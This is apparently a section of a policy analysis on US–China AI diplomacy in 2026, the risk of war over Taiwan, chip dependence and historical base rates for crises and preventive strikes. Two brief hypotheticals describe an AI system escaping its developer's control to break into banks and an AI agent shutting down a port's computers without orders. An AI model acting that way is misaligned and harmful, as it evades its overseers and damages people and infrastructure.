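Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, was the first by an American president since 2017. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the public agenda was mostly trade, Taiwan and Iran, and that neither government's official account mentioned their competition over technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which applies a term from nuclear arms control to the whole relationship. The leaders did discuss AI, and told their officials to arrange further talks.

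These were the first AI talks between the two governments under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two teams met just before Xi's visit to Washington, during consultations on economic and trade issues, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. A government that saw AGI mainly as a military danger might have sent defense officials instead, though Bessent was already handling much of Trump's China diplomacy.

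At the Washington summit on September 24 and 25, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

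The White House called the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name that could easily mislead analysts who search official texts for belief in superintelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

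AI was a small part of the summit, which produced agreements on coal imports and tariffs. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave AI regulation unchanged, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

Both governments have kept the process going. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent announced the launch on November 11, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" later that month. Washington was also tightening controls while it held talks, as the new chip rule took effect eight days after Bessent's announcement.

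An incident channel could prevent some wars. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into American banks, a quick call might persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered an attack. In Fearon's terms, the channel helps with the problem of private information but does little about the commitment problem, because a call cannot stop a country that is about to get AGI from using it later.

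### Whether either government would fight over AGI

Neither the Chinese nor the American record suggests that leaders currently think AGI is worth a war. In 2026, Washington was willing to sell China advanced AI chips and Beijing was limiting how many its companies could buy, so each government passed up an easy way to improve its position in a race to AGI. Neither has publicly threatened to use force over the other's AI, and both put AI on the agenda of trade talks. Either military could have secret plans for such a war, but armed forces plan for many wars that their leaders don't expect to fight.

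The American evidence is less reassuring about the future because it depends so much on who is in office. Biden's advisers came closest to the beliefs that could justify a preventive attack, but they could act on those beliefs peacefully by cutting off China's supply of advanced chips. If China succeeds in making its own, a later president with the same beliefs could no longer slow Chinese AI this way, and would have to choose among negotiation, sabotage, force and accepting that China might get AGI first.

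## Expert judgement and war games on Taiwan

If Washington and Beijing don't think AGI is worth a war, Taiwan remains the most likely cause of one. In May 2026, before Trump had left his talks with Xi, Chinese state media reported that Xi had called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. Sherry Hsiao describes this in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations that September. Specialists have studied the Taiwan dispute for decades, and their surveys and war games are far more detailed than anything available on AGI and war.

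### The dispute

Taiwan was a Japanese colony from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took it over. In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war, and the defeated Nationalists moved the Republic's government to the island. The Communists have never ruled Taiwan but consider it part of China. The United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979. Under a law passed that year, Washington supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons but makes no promise to fight for it, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

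Taiwan became a democracy in the 1980s and 1990s. The Nationalists, now usually called the Kuomintang (KMT), favor closer ties with China. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which emphasizes Taiwan's separate identity, has held the presidency since 2016. A 2005 Chinese law permits force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. Beijing decides for itself when that has happened, so its hopes of unifying with Taiwan peacefully matter a great deal.

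### Whether Beijing gains by waiting

Much of the specialists' reasoning is about whether time favors Beijing, which in Fearon's model means whether China is the rising or the declining state in the dispute.

Taiwanese politics may currently be restraining China. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), unnamed American officials said that Beijing was eager to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government. One official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the DPP wins a fourth consecutive term, especially under the current president, Lai Ching-te.

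In local elections on November 28, 2026, the DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022, though it failed to take Taipei or New Taipei. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the result makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely. If the American officials are right about Beijing's reasoning, the result also makes the use of force more likely after the 2028 election.

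American support for Taiwan can lower or raise the risk of war. Weapons and the prospect of intervention make an attack more likely to fail, but Beijing may take them as proof that it is permanently losing Taiwan. The Asia Society lists a visit by Lai to the United States, a formal deployment of American troops on the island and a new security guarantee among the moves Beijing would find destabilizing. Because weapons can take years to arrive, a large arms sale may also give China a reason to attack before they are delivered. Responsible Statecraft (2023) argues that military preparations alone can't keep the peace, and that Washington must also offer credible assurances about its One China policy.

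Trump has been less supportive. By October 2026 he had held back an arms package worth about $14 billion for months, calling it a "negotiating chip." The delay weakens Taiwan, but it may also lead Beijing to think it can get what it wants by bargaining.

Xi's timetable for unification is hard to determine. He has made unification part of the "national rejuvenation" that China is supposed to complete by 2049. Hsiao writes that Xi, who turned 73 in 2026, has also tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Party rule in his lifetime. American officials say he told the armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, their centenary. Many people have mistaken that order for a date of attack.

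Purges have made the Chinese military's readiness harder to judge. Investigations and expulsions have left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with only two active members, down from seven. One of the two is Xi. *Where There Is No Will* (Hõbepappel, 2026) gives two opposite interpretations of the removal of Zhang Youxia, China's top general. One is that a commission of two busy men seems unlikely to start a war. The other is that Xi may have removed Zhang for thinking an early attack infeasible and preferring to be ready by 2035, in which case Xi now has fewer people around him who would object.

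Officers and officials differ on how ready China is. The official who expected a "sporty" 2028 said that too many pieces were not yet in place for what might be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart 2026) points to years of practical preparation, including ferries modified to launch amphibious armored vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman 2026) reports that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in early December 2026 that China was growing more confident it could take the island. These judgements are compatible, because China could be improving quickly and still be unready. If its forces keep gaining on their opponents, the risk is low now and higher later.

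A war would be ruinously expensive for China, which gives it a reason to avoid one. Most specialists doubt that a Chinese government with a failing economy would attack anyway to distract the public, though some people fear it would. In a survey published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) found that only 21% of American experts and under a third of Taiwanese experts thought a long slump would make China more likely to use force. More of them, 29% of the Americans and 34% of the Taiwanese, thought it would make China less likely to do so.

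### Pressure, blockade or invasion

China already puts pressure on Taiwan through military exercises, trade restrictions and propaganda. Lin and colleagues asked whether China was capable of three stronger measures.

| Measure | What China would do | American experts who thought China could do it | Taiwanese experts who thought so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Use its coast guard and other law enforcement to cut trade with Taiwan | About 90% | 62% |
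| Blockade | Use its armed forces to cut Taiwan off | 80% | 60% |
| Invasion | Land troops on the island | 27% | 17% |

The experts thought China's choice would depend on its goal. They thought it would most likely impose a quarantine to punish Taiwan. If it wanted to force unification at once, about 80% thought a blockade with heavy fighting was likely. Yet about 60% of the American experts and 69% of the Taiwanese experts thought a blockade alone could not achieve unification. Many specialists therefore expect that China, if it sought immediate unification, would begin with a blockade that they think would fail unless it escalated.

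The United States is also more likely to intervene in the more violent cases. Of the American experts, 96% were at least moderately confident that the United States would fight an invasion, but only 63% had some confidence that it would intervene against a quarantine. China could try to stay below the level at which the United States would respond, but misjudge that level.

Invasion may have become more feasible since Lin and colleagues did their survey in late 2023. In *Taiwan* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that large assault ships and mobile piers had improved China's ability to invade or blockade the island with little warning.

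### What experts expect

Three later surveys asked about the likelihood of war. *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) polled US-based specialists in defense and Chinese security for the think tank Defense Priorities. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) questioned former American officials and leading China experts. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of strategists and forecasters from 72 countries, most of whom were probably not China specialists.

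| Survey | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavanagh | Early 2025 | 51 | About 85% thought an invasion of Taiwan unlikely within five years |
| Lin and colleagues | December 2025 | 79 | 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years had risen since a year earlier, and 24% thought it had fallen |
| Aylward and colleagues | November–December 2025 | 447 | 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years |

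Much of the apparent contradiction between Kavanagh's result and Aylward's could come from their different time spans. A respondent who thinks the chance of an attack is 8% a year would consider an attack unlikely within five years (a 34% chance) but likely within ten (57%). The same is true of any constant annual risk between about 7% and 13%. The wording may also matter, since Kavanagh asked about an invasion, while Aylward asked about an attempt to take Taiwan by force, which might include a violent blockade.

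The survey by Lin and colleagues in December 2025 measured only the direction of change in perceived risk. An expert who thought the risk had risen from 1% to 2% would have given the same answer as one who thought it had risen from 20% to 40%. The experts gave mostly political reasons for concern. About 68% agreed that China now saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year earlier, and 77% thought Beijing expected to win at least some concessions from Washington. Only 13% thought the purges had damaged the military enough to prevent a major use of force in the next two years, although the survey preceded the fall of Zhang Youxia.

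Kavanagh suggests that her respondents were calmer than American commanders partly because commanders need to persuade Congress to fund their forces. Her own employer favors a more restrained foreign policy, and about two-thirds of the people she contacted did not reply.

These surveys are also less independent than they look. The Americans whom Lin and colleagues questioned in 2023 included Kavanagh, Shugart and two of the three people who wrote CSIS's report on its invasion war game. A small group of people reads the same studies and answers one another's surveys, so agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if these people worked independently.

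### War games

In a war game, teams play the governments and armed forces of the countries involved, and referees use rules to decide what happens when their forces meet. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, released in January 2023, reports on 24 runs of a game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Retired officers, officials and think-tank experts took part, according to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four simulated weeks.

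In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan stayed autonomous, but at a high price. American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of people, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, if the Chinese fleet could keep landing fresh troops, it would eventually overwhelm Taiwan, possibly in less than ten weeks, so the defenders had to sink it before then.

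For CSIS's *Lights Out?* (2025), Mark Cancian and his colleagues ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan beginning in 2028. China's options ranged from boarding ships to attacking Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces, and Taiwan could submit or try to break through. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so China could do great harm by cutting off the supply. But China also risked heavy losses. In the more violent games, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more. According to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025), the teams were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway.

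That reluctance makes the blockade result more useful than a count of sunken ships for judging the risk of war. The result suggests a limited blockade could become a large war even if neither government wanted one, though real leaders might try harder than players do to stop the escalation.

None of these games measures how likely a war is. The invasion game, for example, began every run with a Chinese invasion. Winning most of its 24 runs does not mean that the United States would probably win a real war, because the designers chose which assumptions to vary and how often. The United States was heavily involved in nearly every version, although Kavanagh's respondents were divided on whether American troops would fight. The Pentagon's own games are secret, and The Washington Times (2023) reports that China is often said to win them.

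The games can still affect the chance of war if leaders learn from them. A Chinese leader who believed CSIS's results would see invasion as a poor gamble, while an American president who believed them might hesitate to intervene.

The invasion game also shows how specialists could include AI in their models. CSIS based its rules partly on past military operations and partly on "Pk", the probability that a weapon destroys its target. A designer who expected AI to improve the targeting of anti-ship missiles could raise the missiles' Pk and see whether the Chinese fleet sank sooner. But past operations are a poor guide to the entirely new kinds of weapons that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

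### The American intelligence assessment

In its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It also judged that they preferred to avoid force and knew a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies expected Beijing to weigh its military readiness, Taiwan's politics and actions, and the likelihood of American intervention. The tone was calmer than the Pentagon's in late 2025, when, according to Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The two assessments are consistent, because China could prepare to win a war by 2027 without planning to start one that year.

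By October, officials were telling Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. A Trump adviser, however, told Axios after the May summit that there was now a "much higher likelihood" of a Chinese move on Taiwan within five years, and that the American chip supply would not be ready for it (Kapper, 2026, *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*).

The Washington Times (2026) quotes China experts who call the March assessment's judgement about 2027 faulty. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, makes the more useful objection that the public version analyzes only an invasion. Many specialists think a quarantine or blockade is more likely, so a low estimate for invasion leaves out much of the danger.

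### Chips as a reason for peace

AI matters to the Taiwan dispute mainly because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but depend on TSMC to make them. Hsiao notes that Nvidia's newest AI platform relies on 150 suppliers and other partners in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip.

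In his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, the journalist Craig Addison popularized the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. The argument is that China would lose a vital supply of chips if it attacked, and that the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its own supply.

Hsiao thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before the AI race, and would want it even if the island made nothing of value. Chinese regulators are considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips. If Hsiao is right, the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry now depends more on American fear of losing the chips than on Chinese fear.

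Greater American dependence on Taiwanese chips should help to deter China from attacking Taiwan, but it could still increase the risk of a US–China war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 10% chance of attacking Taiwan and the United States has a 50% chance of fighting if it does. The risk of a US–China war is then 5%. If dependence on chips raises the chance of American intervention to 80%, the risk of war falls only if the chance of an attack drops below 6.25%. If it drops only to 7%, Taiwan is safer, but the risk of a US–China war rises to 5.6%.

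### Chips as a reason for war

Some analysts worry that American export controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", because China has less to lose by attacking if it can't buy the best chips made there. The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and other goods. A war would also threaten its foreign trade, its armed forces and perhaps the Party's hold on power. With so many other deterrents, removing this one would matter only to a leader who was already close to attacking.

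Another worry is that China might invade to seize the factories. Hsiao is skeptical because China is teaching its own companies to do without TSMC's factories, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to seize them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate, since they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of equipment, materials and software. Almost 80% of Kavanagh's experts thought that control of Taiwan would bring China only low to moderate economic benefits. However, she had excluded people who worked narrowly on economics or technology, so those who knew the chip industry best may not have been asked.

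Hsiao's evidence is weaker against the fear that China will lose a reason for restraint, because a government preparing for a war that might destroy the factories would also tell its companies to find other suppliers. Some Chinese buyers also clearly still want the advanced chips. The Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine people, one of them an Nvidia employee, for smuggling AI servers to China.

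The argument closest to the AI-focused analysts' concerns is that China might destroy Taiwan's chip factories, or stop their exports, to slow American AI. If Beijing believed that American superintelligence would leave it powerless, the factories would be an obvious target because they are close to China and the United States can't replace them quickly. Trump expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of his term, but Hsiao doubts that new American factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

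An attack on the factories has serious weaknesses as a way to stop AGI, though. American companies could go on training models with the chips they already had, so if AGI were only months away, the loss of future chips would come too late. China would also be destroying an industry that it regards as Chinese, and risking war with the United States. The attack would make most sense if AGI were several years away and needed far more computing power than American companies had.

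If China wanted to cut off the supply of chips for American AI, a blockade would work better than bombing. Chip factories use a lot of electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly 98% of its energy, so China could halt production without attacking the factories, then let it resume in return for concessions. A blockade that Beijing began because of an election would cut off the supply just as thoroughly, even if Beijing didn't intend it to, and Washington might not be able to tell whether the aim was to stop AGI.

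If China wanted to slow American AI, it would have to act against Taiwan before the new chip factories in the United States opened, whereas if it simply wanted the island, it would do better to wait. Once the United States made more chips at home, it would have less reason to fight for Taiwan.

### The place of AI in specialists' models

The researchers who surveyed Taiwan specialists mostly did not ask about AI, just as Stares left out technological trends. None of Kavanagh's 25 questions mentions AI or chips, and neither report by Lin and colleagues includes a question on AI. The American intelligence agencies call AI a defining technology of the century, but in a separate chapter from their discussion of Taiwan. There, they mention chips only as one of the things a war would disrupt.

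Aylward and colleagues did ask about AGI. Of their respondents, 58% expected it by 2036, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28% expected both events, since the two figures add up to 128%. The published findings cover the events separately, so they don't show whether those people thought one would affect the other.

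Specialists could add AI to their existing models, because it would change the weight of existing causes of a war over Taiwan. AI-guided weapons would change military readiness, and dependence on chips already affects the American commitment. AI also affects whether Beijing gains by waiting. Chinese leaders would have another reason to be patient if they expected AI to strengthen their economy and armed forces, but they might decide to take Taiwan while they still could if they expected it to give the United States a lasting advantage.

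The specialists' models don't include a China that attacks because of American AI, whatever happens in Taiwan. The evidence from 2026 gives specialists little reason to add this scenario, since Xi repeatedly raised Taiwan in his talks with Trump and did not publicly call American AI a threat to China's survival. Taiwan's 2028 election could provide a test. If the KMT won and reopened talks with Beijing, the models would predict a much lower risk of war. If China still prepared to cut off the island's chips as American AI advanced, that would be strong evidence that AI had become a separate cause of war risk.

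## Past US–China crises and preventive strikes as base rates

Specialists who think war over Taiwan is unlikely can point to history as well as to surveys and war games. The United States and China have had several dangerous confrontations since 1954 without going to war. Analysts who fear an attack over AGI can point to cases where governments bombed nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran to keep a rival from growing stronger.

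### Seven crises

Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, has studied US–China crises for decades. *Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) collects case studies by American and Chinese authors. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) defines a crisis as a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to basic interests, limited time to respond, and a raised chance of fighting or severe damage to relations. The last condition is broader than usual, so the definition includes disputes that were never likely to end in war.

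The 1954–55 crisis was over small islands just off the Chinese coast, which the Nationalists had garrisoned and used for spying and subversion on the mainland. In September 1954, Chinese artillery began shelling one of them, Quemoy, partly to deter the United States from signing a defense treaty with Taiwan, but it signed the treaty that December. The most dangerous moment came the following March, when President Eisenhower and his secretary of state spoke publicly of using tactical nuclear weapons. Eisenhower compared these to conventional weapons until intelligence analysts estimated that using them might cause 12 to 14 million casualties on the mainland. The two governments had no direct line to each other. Tension eased after China's premier, Zhou Enlai, offered in April to negotiate, and ambassadors began talks in Geneva that August.

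China shelled Quemoy again in August 1958. Mao wanted to use the tension to build enthusiasm for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of rapid industrialization. American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of the island, and Washington again threatened to use nuclear weapons. Ambassadors met in Warsaw, though both sides often used such talks for propaganda. China announced a ceasefire in October and later resumed shelling only on odd-numbered days. Swaine thinks Mao was very careful to avoid a battle with American forces, but American leaders did not fully understand this.

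By the next crisis, China had nuclear weapons and diplomatic relations with Washington. In 1995, the United States went back on an assurance to Beijing and let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, Cornell. China responded with missile tests and exercises. It held more before Taiwan's first direct presidential election in March 1996, firing missiles into the sea on either side of the island. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Officials who had known each other for years talked directly throughout, and the crisis ended when China finished its exercises just after the election. Many analysts think China sped up its military modernization because it had been unable to keep the carriers away.

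The next two crises began with accidents. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Beijing at first refused to talk and orchestrated attacks on American diplomatic buildings in China, which could easily have killed someone. The crisis began to ease only after President Clinton apologized and ordered American missions in China to fly their flags at half-mast. Many Chinese still believe the bombing was deliberate.

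In April 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot flew too close to an American EP-3 surveillance plane, collided with it and died. The collision could also have killed the 24 Americans on board, but they landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained them. The two governments were slow to start talking, and senior officials on both sides made angry public statements. China released the crew after eleven days, in return for a letter in which the American ambassador said Washington was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing.

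Swaine's list of crises ends in 2020, but two later confrontations also fit his definition. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, although Xi had warned President Biden about the issue by phone a few days earlier. China fired missiles over and around the island and canceled several military dialogues with the United States, which postponed a long-range missile test to avoid adding to the tension. China ended its exercises after about a week, and the two presidents met in November.

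In early 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and the secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing until June. Nobody died, and the shootdown ended the immediate problem, but the two militaries did not agree to restore regular contacts until Biden and Xi met that November.

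Beijing was slow or unwilling to talk at the start of the 1999, 2001 and 2023 crises, although by 2023 a telephone link had connected the two defense ministries for fifteen years. Swaine argues that most agreements between the two countries are "rules of the road" for ships and aircraft and do little to prepare the leaders who would make the main decisions. The communication channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could fail in the same way if nobody in Beijing is willing to answer.

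### The risk of war per crisis

None of the seven crises led to war, but seven cases are too few to show that the risk was small. If an event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen in the next trial as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no wars in seven crises, the estimated chance that the next crisis will lead to war is 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%.

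Laplace's rule initially assumes that every risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, so it would have put the chance of war in the first crisis at 50%. Many statisticians prefer a variant that adds half a war and half a peaceful crisis to the record, instead of one of each. This variant gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%.

The true risk could be much higher than either figure. If each crisis had a 35% chance of leading to war, seven in a row would still end peacefully about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the record is therefore compatible with any risk up to about 35% per crisis.

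The result also depends on which cases an analyst counts.

| Cases | Number | Wars | Laplace's rule | Highest risk compatible with the record at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven crises | 7 | 0 | 11% | 35% |
| The seven and Korea | 8 | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| Swaine's list, with Korea as the only war | 9 | 1 | 18% | 43% |
| Swaine's list, with Korea and Vietnam as wars | 9 | 2 | 27% | 55% |
| The seven and five smaller incidents | 12 | 0 | 7% | 22% |
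| The seven and 180 aircraft intercepts | 187 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The Korean War is the most important case for the base rate because it is the only clear war between the United States and China. In the fall of 1950, American forces crossed into North Korea despite repeated Chinese warnings, which US officials took for a bluff. China sent in its army, and the two countries fought until 1953. An analyst who excludes Korea will get a low estimate whatever the true risk is. There are reasons to exclude it, since a war was already under way and China had no nuclear weapons, but a war over Taiwan might also begin without the United States and draw it in later.

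Swaine's nine crises include Korea, Vietnam and a scare in October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. He counts the Taiwan Strait crises of 1995 and 1996 separately. He lists Vietnam as one of two crises that led to direct military conflict, but writes elsewhere that Washington averted a direct conflict there by respecting Chinese warnings. Chinese anti-aircraft crews shot at American planes over North Vietnam, so historians could reasonably count one US–China war or two.

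The five smaller incidents, all of which Swaine mentions, are a dispute over Taiwanese referendums in 2007–08, a near-collision with the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, two near-collisions between warships in 2018 and 2023, and the 2020 scare. An analyst could also include routine encounters, such as the more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft that the Pentagon counted in the two years to the fall of 2023.

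Laplace's rule gives implausibly high estimates of war risk for events as common as these intercepts. At 90 intercepts a year, a 0.5% risk from each would imply a 38% chance of war every year. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the imaginary war that the rule adds to the record.

The seven crises give a more sensible result. They came about once a decade, so an 11% risk of war in each implies a risk of about 1% a year, or 9% over nine years. Metaculus forecasters gave 15% for the nine years to 2035. The estimates for 2026 imply that about one severe Taiwan crisis in twenty would lead to a US–China war, which is also compatible with the record.

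However, the seven crises happened under different conditions, so they were not repeated trials of the same event. Two took place before China had nuclear weapons. Using only the other five raises the estimate to 14% and the upper limit to 45%. Leaders also learn from earlier crises, as American leaders did when they took Chinese warnings more seriously in Vietnam than in Korea. But the military balance has changed since 1996. China could now threaten American carriers, so its government might be less willing to back down.

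### Attacks on nuclear programs

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. In other cases, leaders considered an attack and decided against it.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, before the first Chinese test. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s and mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. In July 1963, he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and said the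 bomb would make China "more restrained". The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed looking into a nuclear attack as well.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against attacking China's nuclear program. He concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because the United States could strike China with nuclear weapons and China could not strike back. In April 1964, he wrote that bombing might delay the program by only four or five years. He also warned that the bombers might miss facilities American intelligence had not found, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and rebuild underground. On September 15, 1964, seven weeks before the presidential election, President Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's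 nuclear test go ahead. They left open the possibility of an attack if the United States and China were already fighting.

American intelligence analysts wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. Since China didn't seem to have enough, they predicted in August 1964 that it would not test a bomb that year. China exploded a uranium bomb on October 16. Kennedy had feared that China would attack its neighbors once it had the bomb, but it did not. Burr and Richelson think that bombing China would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good.

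Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces. Historians still don't know whether the threat was serious. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack. By then, China had a small number of nuclear weapons. Its leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing in October, around the time the two governments opened border talks.

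Israel has been more willing to attack. In 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then built up a larger, secret program, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate, because he could avoid admitting the loss.

The attacks on Iran began with sabotage, cyberattacks and the killing of scientists. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. American officials said this had set the nuclear program back by about two years, but a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. A much larger war began on February 28, 2026. Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, repeatedly named destroying the nuclear program as one of their main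 aims, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that nuclear facilities came under attack again. Yet in June 2026, UN inspectors reported very little change since just before the war.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites since the June 2025 attacks, Murphy reported in November (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In June 2025, Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, not far below weapons grade. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) says the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since then. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA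 expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The attacks have therefore left Washington and Israel knowing less about the program, which could make them want to attack again.

Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs long before she wrote about AI. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack if they expected the other state to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers,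 and states would accept serious consequences if they thought the threat was grave enough. According to a record of replications of the paper, other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same result for the effect of violent conflict, but they used the original data, so they didn't test the choice of cases.

The study covers only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so it supports the AI-focused analysts' fears less than it seems to. A government willing to risk Iraqi air raids would not necessarily risk losing several cities to nuclear retaliation.

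Of the five cases since 1960 described here (China twice, Iraq, Syria and Iran), three ended in an attack. Laplace's rule gives a 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, chance that the next case will too, about five times the estimate from the seven crises. The figure is probably too high, because decisions not to bomb can stay secret for decades and so are more likely than attacks to be missing from the count. One official's account of Kennedy's thinking, for instance, remained classified until 1994.

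### Which record fits an AI crisis

AI could start a crisis through an accident or a breakthrough. In an accident, a Chinese AI agent might shut down an American port's computers without orders from anyone. A breakthrough would start a crisis when one government learned that the other was close to AGI.

The seven crises, particularly those of 1999 and 2001, are a reasonable guide to an accident, since Beijing could apologize, pay for the damage and shut down the agent. The main difference is that in 1999 and 2001 both governments soon knew whose aircraft had been involved, and argued mostly about intent and blame. After a cyberattack, Washington might not know who was responsible, and Beijing might not know whether one of its own systems had done it. Beijing would hesitate to apologize until it knew, and Washington might retaliate in the meantime, so the risk of war could be higher than in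 the earlier accidents.

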